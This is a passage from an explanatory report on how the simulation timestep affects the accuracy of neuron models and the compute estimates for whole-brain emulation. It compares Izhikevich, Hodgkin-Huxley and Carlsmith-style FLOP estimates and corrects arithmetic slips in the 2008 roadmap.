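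Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, repeated the comparison by finding the timestep each model needs for an accurate solution. They tested three numerical methods and five timesteps, and judged accuracy by the voltage during a spike and by the firing frequency. The plain integrate-and-fire model still needed the least computation. Izhikevich's model needed about as much as the Hodgkin-Huxley model, so its large advantage disappeared. Izhikevich's model takes 13 FLOPs per update, so a timestep of 0.01 ms requires 1,300 FLOPs per millisecond. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the model at 10 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond for a coarse simulation and at hundreds or thousands for an accurate one.

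This model is so sensitive because of its reset. Just before the peak, the voltage is rising faster and faster, so a small timing error changes the state the neuron restarts from. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, ran three models at 70 spikes per second with 0.05 ms Euler steps. After one second, Izhikevich's model lagged by almost a whole interval between spikes, about 14 ms, while the lag in the Hodgkin-Huxley model was negligible. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no reset and produce the spike through a continuous change in voltage.

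A later paper by the same three researchers, *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020), found that Izhikevich's model took the longest to run of those tested, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model ran quickly and was the most accurate. The integrate-and-fire model was among the least accurate. The researchers judged computational demands by run time and argued that FLOP counts are a poor guide to them. The exact order of the models therefore depends on how one measures computational demands and accuracy, but neither re-test supports the original hundredfold gap.

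Both re-tests measure how closely a simulation follows the exact solution of its equations. But Izhikevich's equations are a simplification, designed to reproduce the firing patterns of cortical cells. If the 1 ms version produces the right patterns, a user may reasonably treat it as a model in its own right, even though it solves the equations badly. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) still recommends a 1 ms resolution on the grounds that the resulting activity is accurate enough. The figure of 13 FLOPs then applies only to the 1 ms version, so an estimate cannot combine it with the accuracy of a smaller timestep.

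### When exact spike trains are the wrong standard

Shorter timesteps bring a simulation of a single neuron closer to one correct answer, but a computer may be unable to reach such an answer for a large network. Morrison and colleagues point out that their network was chaotic, so adding the same numbers in a different order completely changed the spike patterns within a short time. They therefore used the single neuron to measure accuracy and the network only to measure running time.

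*Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) showed the effect on a larger scale, in a simulation of a million neurons. Altering a single spike reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real cortex may behave similarly, since London and colleagues estimate that one extra spike triggers about 28 more. Synapses and ion channels are noisy, so a real brain could not repeat its own spike train from the same starting point, and it makes little sense to require a simulation to do so.

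A fairer standard is whether the simulation has the same statistics as the original, such as firing rates, synchrony and the spread of intervals between spikes, or whether it produces the same behaviour. One way to test a timestep is to run the network many times at 1 ms and at 0.1 ms with different random inputs. If a statistic differs no more between the two sets of runs than it does within each set, the 1 ms step is good enough for that statistic.

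Some numerical errors can still matter in a chaotic network, however. Unlike noise, a time grid lines spikes up, and Euler's method speeds up or slows down all neurons of the same kind together. A simulation could therefore pass a test of its average firing rate and still fail one of synchrony. The underlying question is whether an inexact simulation stays close to some true solution that started from slightly different conditions, a property mathematicians call shadowing. Shelley and Tao note that this question remains open for networks of neurons, and concede that high accuracy may turn out not to be essential.

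*EvtSNN* introduces an event-driven simulator and compares it with Brian2, a widely used time-driven one. At a 1 ms step, Brian2's voltages were less accurate and the firing pattern changed, though it stayed mostly similar overall. Neurons whose spikes failed to match often came back into agreement, because the effect of earlier errors on the voltage gradually fades and the voltage follows the input. Whether such recovery is typical depends on how strongly the neurons drive one another, since strong connections can amplify an error before it fades.

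### Replacing the equations with a trained network

A program can also take longer steps if it does not solve the neuron's equations. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London simulated a detailed model of a large cortical cell with fine timesteps, then trained a deep neural network to predict its output from its synaptic input. The network reproduced the simulated cell's spikes well at a resolution of 1 ms. It uses the recent history of the input, so it does not have to track each ion channel in fine timesteps.

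Even with the longer step, the network needed about 10⁷ operations per millisecond. A conventional model with several hundred compartments, each at Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOPs, would need a little under 10⁶, although a compartment with more kinds of channel needs more. Much of the difficulty of imitating the detailed model came from its NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them, a far simpler network could imitate it.

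The figure of 10⁷ is the compute used by one successful imitation, and a smaller network might do as well. It also applies to only one type of cell, under the kinds of input used in training. Still, it shows that a longer timestep need not reduce compute in the way a simple multiplication assumes, because updating the network every millisecond can take more compute in total than many small updates of the original equations.

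### Steps and speeds in large simulations

The steps that researchers use in practice depend heavily on their machines. In 2004 Izhikevich ran 1,000 of his model neurons in real time with 1 ms steps on an ordinary desktop computer. *Accuracy and Efficiency in Fixed-Point Neural ODE Solvers* also uses 1 ms steps for his model on SpiNNaker to keep up with real time, and uses a better numerical method to try to recover some of the lost accuracy. The striatum simulations, which had Hodgkin-Huxley-type neurons, used steps 200 times shorter. These choices show which steps were practical for a project with a given model, but are weak evidence of what a brain requires.

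In the largest recent simulation, Lu and colleagues modeled 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as the human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on more than 14,000 graphics processors (Wang and Aimone, 2024, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*). Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 65 to 118.8 times slower than real time, at average firing rates of 7 to 30 spikes per second. Lu and colleagues tuned and checked the model against brain scans that track blood oxygen, a signal that takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a good match cannot show whether the model's millisecond timing is right.

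The most detailed recent example is a smaller simulation, of a whole mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced in November 2025. It ran on the supercomputer Fugaku and has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It follows the flow of ions and the voltage in many compartments of each neuron, so its timestep has to be short enough for fast ion channels as well as spikes. The simulation shows that a computer can run a model of this kind at that size, but finding out how much longer the timestep could be would take repeated runs at different timesteps.

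Wang and Aimone suggest that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons, rather than synapses, account for most of the compute. Halving the timestep would then nearly double the compute.

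## How published brain compute estimates choose the timestep

Researchers rarely base whole-brain compute estimates on tests of different timesteps. They usually choose a level of detail, pick a round number of updates per second that seems to suit it, and multiply by that number.

Some older estimates give the timestep only implicitly, as a rate. Sandberg and Bostrom list one from 1999 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second (one every 5 ms) to get 2 × 10¹⁶. Dix (2005) used 100 cycles per second, or one every 10 ms. Bostrom's own 1998 estimate also multiplies by 100 per second, but as a firing rate. Both kinds of rate have the same effect on the total, but recordings can correct only the firing rate. If neurons average one spike per second or less, as Carlsmith thinks, Bostrom's figure falls at least a hundredfold,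 while an estimate that counts cycles stays the same.

### The steps in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom give three reasons for using a short timestep for spikes. People recognise what they see too quickly for neurons to average their firing over a long interval, recordings show precise correlations between neurons, and learning at synapses can depend on the order of spikes. They concede that the evidence is incomplete but think it "probably conservative" to assume that an emulation needs a resolution finer than 0.4–1.4 ms, the range they took from the cat recordings. Conservative here means erring towards overestimating the computing power needed.

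Sandberg and Bostrom's numerical argument leads them to suggest a shorter timestep, 0.1 ms, for an emulation that doesn't follow individual ion channels. Ion channels open in about 0.1 ms, and the equations for a spike are stiff, which means that some variables change far faster than others and force a solver to take small steps. An emulation that follows individual channels and enzymes would need a timestep 10 to 1,000 times shorter, or 0.01 to 0.0001 ms.

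They then estimate the compute for a human brain at several levels of detail, assuming that the emulation runs in real time.

| Level of model | Elements | Steps per second | Timestep | Printed FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10² | 10 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10³ | 1 ms | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10⁴ | 0.1 ms | 10²² |
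| Metabolites, proteins and protein states | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ variables | 10⁴ | 0.1 ms | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10²¹ variables | 10⁶ | 0.001 ms | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² ms | 10⁴³ |

The compute required grows by 28 orders of magnitude from the population model to the single-molecule model. Shorter timesteps account for 13 of those orders, more elements for 12, and more arithmetic per element for three.

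The timesteps in the table don't always match the argument. A resolution finer than 0.4 ms would take more than 2,500 steps per second, but the table lists 1,000 for the spiking network. Each row also uses one timestep for everything it covers, although chemical processes in neurons run on timescales from less than a millisecond to weeks. Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene expression takes minutes to hours, so a simulation could update it much less often than the voltage. Their estimates for the levels that include chemistry don't account for this saving.

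In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, participants seemed to agree that emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolites. Carlsmith warns that they were probably far from representative. The published compute estimates for those two levels differ by seven orders of magnitude, and the timestep accounts for only one of them.

Sandberg and Bostrom accepted rough numbers because they expected computing power per dollar to grow tenfold every four to six years. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the compute required, such as a move from 1 ms to 0.1 ms steps, would delay emulation by only about five years. Their faster trend, which implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019, proved too optimistic. Carlsmith gives a 2020 price of about $10,000 for a graphics processor with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1 million bought about 10¹⁶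 FLOP/s, which was still well ahead of their slower trend.

### Three slips in the arithmetic

Three of the roadmap's FLOP/s figures don't follow from the assumptions printed beside them. The third comes from a separate list of estimates, in which Sandberg and Bostrom model every neuron as 10,000 compartments and run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each.

| Estimate | Calculation | Printed FLOP/s | Corrected FLOP/s |
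|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections × 10 FLOPs × 10³ steps | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ FLOPs per ms × 10³ ms | 10²² | 10²¹ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley compartments | 10¹⁵ compartments × 1,200 FLOPs per ms × 10³ ms | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith pointed out the inconsistency in the spiking-network figure. The corrections to the other two are fresh recalculations, not published ones.

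For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom state that each compartment requires 10³ FLOPs per millisecond, which should be multiplied by the 10³ milliseconds in a second. The printed 10²² results from multiplying by the 10⁴ timesteps in a second instead, as if 10³ FLOPs covered only one 0.1 ms step. Using 10³ FLOPs per millisecond for each of the 10¹⁶ state variables would also give 10²², but the stated requirement is per compartment, and Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 already covers all the variables of a Hodgkin-Huxley model.

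The estimate for Hodgkin-Huxley compartments is instead a thousand times too small, because it uses 1,200 FLOPs per second where the correct figure is 1,200 per millisecond.

These two estimates describe nearly the same model, but their printed figures differ by a factor of more than 8,000. After correction they agree to within 20%, which is good evidence that confusion between steps, milliseconds and seconds caused the gap. These errors hardly affect the roadmap's broad forecast, since a factor of ten shifts a predicted date by only about five years, but they matter much more to anyone who uses a single figure from it as the brain's computing power.

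### Carlsmith's costs per spike and per step

Carlsmith avoids most of the timestep problem at synapses by counting FLOPs per spike. He estimates 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, which comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that reach synapses each second. One FLOP is enough to add a synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. A hundred also covers the gradual change in the receiving cell's channels, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 at 40 FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within a similar range.

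If Carlsmith counted 1 FLOP per synapse for every 1 ms step, rather than only for spikes, the total would start at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at or above the top of his range. With a 0.1 ms step, it would be ten times higher. Carlsmith acknowledges that much depends on this choice. Counting only spikes is hardest to justify if a synapse's internal chemistry changes all the time.

Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to another, are an exception. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a simulation can treat them as connections that update at every timestep. With 1 ms steps, one electrical synapse would need as many updates as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second. Carlsmith doubts electrical synapses would add much to the total, mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor.

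He does count compute at every timestep for what he calls firing decisions, the calculations that turn a neuron's inputs into spikes. His main examples are below.

| Model of the firing decision | FLOPs per update | Timestep | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |
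| Deep network imitating a detailed neuron | 10⁷ | 1 ms | about 10²¹ |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 10,000 times as much compute as a ReLU, the simple function in many artificial neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Cutting the timestep from 10 ms to 0.1 ms accounts for a factor of 100, and more arithmetic per update accounts for the remaining factor of about 100.

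The 10 ms step is a ballpark figure that also appears in a model of the retina, and the other steps come with the neuron models. Carlsmith didn't derive any of them from recordings. He uses the ReLU as his low estimate, regards Izhikevich's model as a decent default, and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more than the brain's tasks require. His overall range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance they need more than 10²¹.

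The default of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s depends on how accurate the simulation must be. If Izhikevich's model needs 0.01 ms steps to solve its equations properly, as in the example based on Skocik and Long's re-test, its compute rises to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Carlsmith instead asks whether a simple model can predict what neurons do. One simplified model in his survey predicted 96% of a detailed model neuron's spikes to within 2 ms. This result is encouraging if errors of 2 ms are harmless, but it cannot show whether they affect what the brain does.

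### Rates, timing and the case for shorter steps

Carlsmith supports his guess that firing rates are often enough by noting that some brain implants already work with rates, counting spikes in bins of 20 or 100 ms. He also argues that the brain withstands noise that shifts its spikes, which would be surprising if every spike had to arrive at an exact moment. But knowing whether neurons encode information in rates or in spike times would not be enough to choose a timestep, because a modeller would still have to know how accurately to predict those rates or times. Nobody understands the tasks of most neurons well enough to test how much accuracy is needed.

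Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than 0.01 ms between a sound's arrival at each ear, although their spikes last about 1 ms. Carlsmith points out that such precise cells may be rare, or may achieve their precision by combining many less precise inputs. If every neuron needed a 0.01 ms step, simulating the brain with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁷.

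He also mentions Hansel and colleagues' finding that networks of simple neurons can need very short steps to synchronise correctly. By contrast, Eliasmith typically uses 1 ms steps, and his simulated networks can recognise numbers and continue sequences, so a network can evidently do useful work without reproducing the exact solution of its equations. But these networks are far simpler than a brain, and their success doesn't show that an existing brain would keep its abilities if it were simulated at the same step.

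Dendrites could make the timestep matter more. Their branches can combine inputs in complicated ways before passing them on. Because the branches form a tree, the number of these operations cannot exceed the number of inputs, and on Carlsmith's assumptions they raise the compute by at most a factor of about 11. But that limit applies when every input already needs a FLOP at every timestep, and he counts FLOPs only for spikes.

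If a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per 1 ms step and needs 1 FLOP. If the neuron also has 100 branches that each perform a 10-FLOP operation at every step, the branches need 1,000 FLOPs per step. Counting synaptic FLOPs only when spikes arrive removes the work at idle synapses, but the total still includes the branch operations, which run at every step even when the branches are idle.

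### Computing the firing decision less often

The number of steps would matter less if a program did not have to decide at each step whether the neuron fires. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then calculate its output for the whole period. The period would have to be shorter than the time the neuron's own spikes take to affect its inputs through other cells. The calculation would also have to use fewer operations than the steps it replaces, which is not true of the deep network in the table.

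Sarpeshkar's estimate appears to count only 1 ms of Hodgkin-Huxley computation per spike. At one spike per second, 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what continuous simulation requires. But a program has to track the voltage between spikes to determine when the next one occurs, so this reduction is realistic only if a much simpler calculation can track it.

### Why bandwidth grows more slowly than compute

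Finer timing increases the information a spike can carry much more slowly than it increases the number of steps. If a neuron fires once per second and the exact millisecond matters, its spike can fall into any of 1,000 time bins. Naming one of them takes

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits.

Locating a spike within one second takes about 13.3 bits with 0.1 ms bins (10,000 possibilities) and about 16.6 bits with 0.01 ms bins. Making the bins ten times finer adds only about 3.3 bits per spike, but a time-driven simulation with a timestep equal to the bin width then needs ten times as many updates. The 3.3 bits are also an upper limit on the information gained, because some or all of them may be noise from jitter.

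Christiano used the figure of 10 bits per spike to estimate how much information neurons send one another. At one spike per second, 10¹¹ neurons send 10¹² bits per second, or about 10¹¹ bytes. Carlsmith describes a way to turn such figures into a compute estimate by comparing the brain with a graphics processor that moves more data than that and performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the brain balances communication and computation in a similar way, it may need no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This kind of estimate barely depends on the timestep, because a resolution of 0.1 ms would raise the number of bits by only a third.

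Carlsmith gives the argument from bandwidth little weight, and caution is reasonable because a limited flow of information doesn't limit the computation done on it. He gives the example of a number about 800 bits long that took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. Neurons are presumably not doing anything like that, but their limited bandwidth alone cannot rule out difficult calculations.

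### Emulating a brain and matching its abilities

Sandberg and Bostrom have good reason to choose a fine timestep, because a process they leave out might turn out to be necessary for a faithful copy of a brain. Carlsmith is interested only in what the brain can do, so before choosing a fine timestep he needs evidence that the detail a coarser one omits affects the brain's abilities.

His comparison with a computer chip shows how large the difference can be. Simulating a graphics processor with 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a billion clock ticks per second would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, at one FLOP per transistor per tick. The chip itself performs only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the simulation would use about 200,000 times as much compute as the chip's own useful work. Nobody knows whether neurons are more like the chip's transistors or more like its arithmetic units.

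Most of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from what they count, not from the timestep. Sandberg and Bostrom count 10¹⁵ connections or compartments, while Carlsmith counts 10¹¹ neurons, so their estimates differ by about four orders of magnitude even at the same timestep. At 1 ms, which both use for simple spiking neurons, the roadmap's corrected figure is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Carlsmith's figure for firing decisions is about 10¹⁵. At 0.1 ms, which both use for Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the figures are 10²¹ and 10¹⁷.

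Different aims can justify the gap for Hodgkin-Huxley models, since a faithful copy may need the separate voltages along each dendrite. They are a weaker justification for spiking networks, where a hybrid simulation can skip synapses that have nothing to compute and still get the same result.

Because noise and chaos rule out an exact copy, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that it behaves as the original might have. A timestep meets this standard if the errors it introduces stay within the noise and add no patterns of their own.

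### The 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the roadmap's definition of emulation and require a model to reproduce the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The timestep then depends on which level is necessary, which they treat as an open question. They propose to answer it by first building detailed emulations of worms, zebrafish and flies.

The estimates for Izhikevich's model, 10 to 40 FLOPs per neuron per simulated millisecond for a coarse simulation and hundreds or thousands for an accurate one, imply very different timesteps. At 13 FLOPs per update, 10 to 40 FLOPs allow one to three updates per millisecond, or a step of roughly 0.3 to 1 ms. Hundreds of FLOPs imply steps between about 0.1 and 0.01 ms, and thousands imply still shorter ones. A more elaborate numerical method would use more FLOPs per update and take fewer steps. For 10¹¹ neurons, the coarse simulation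 needs 1 to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the accurate one between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, not counting synapses.

For mammalian-scale brains, however, Zanichelli and colleagues see memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits, ahead of raw processing power. Memory capacity hardly depends on the timestep. Sandberg and Bostrom put storage at 8,000 terabytes for the spiking network with 1 ms steps and 10,000 terabytes for the electrophysiological model with 0.1 ms steps. A shorter step makes processors read and update the neurons' states more often, but at a given firing rate it doesn't increase the number of spikes they send one another.
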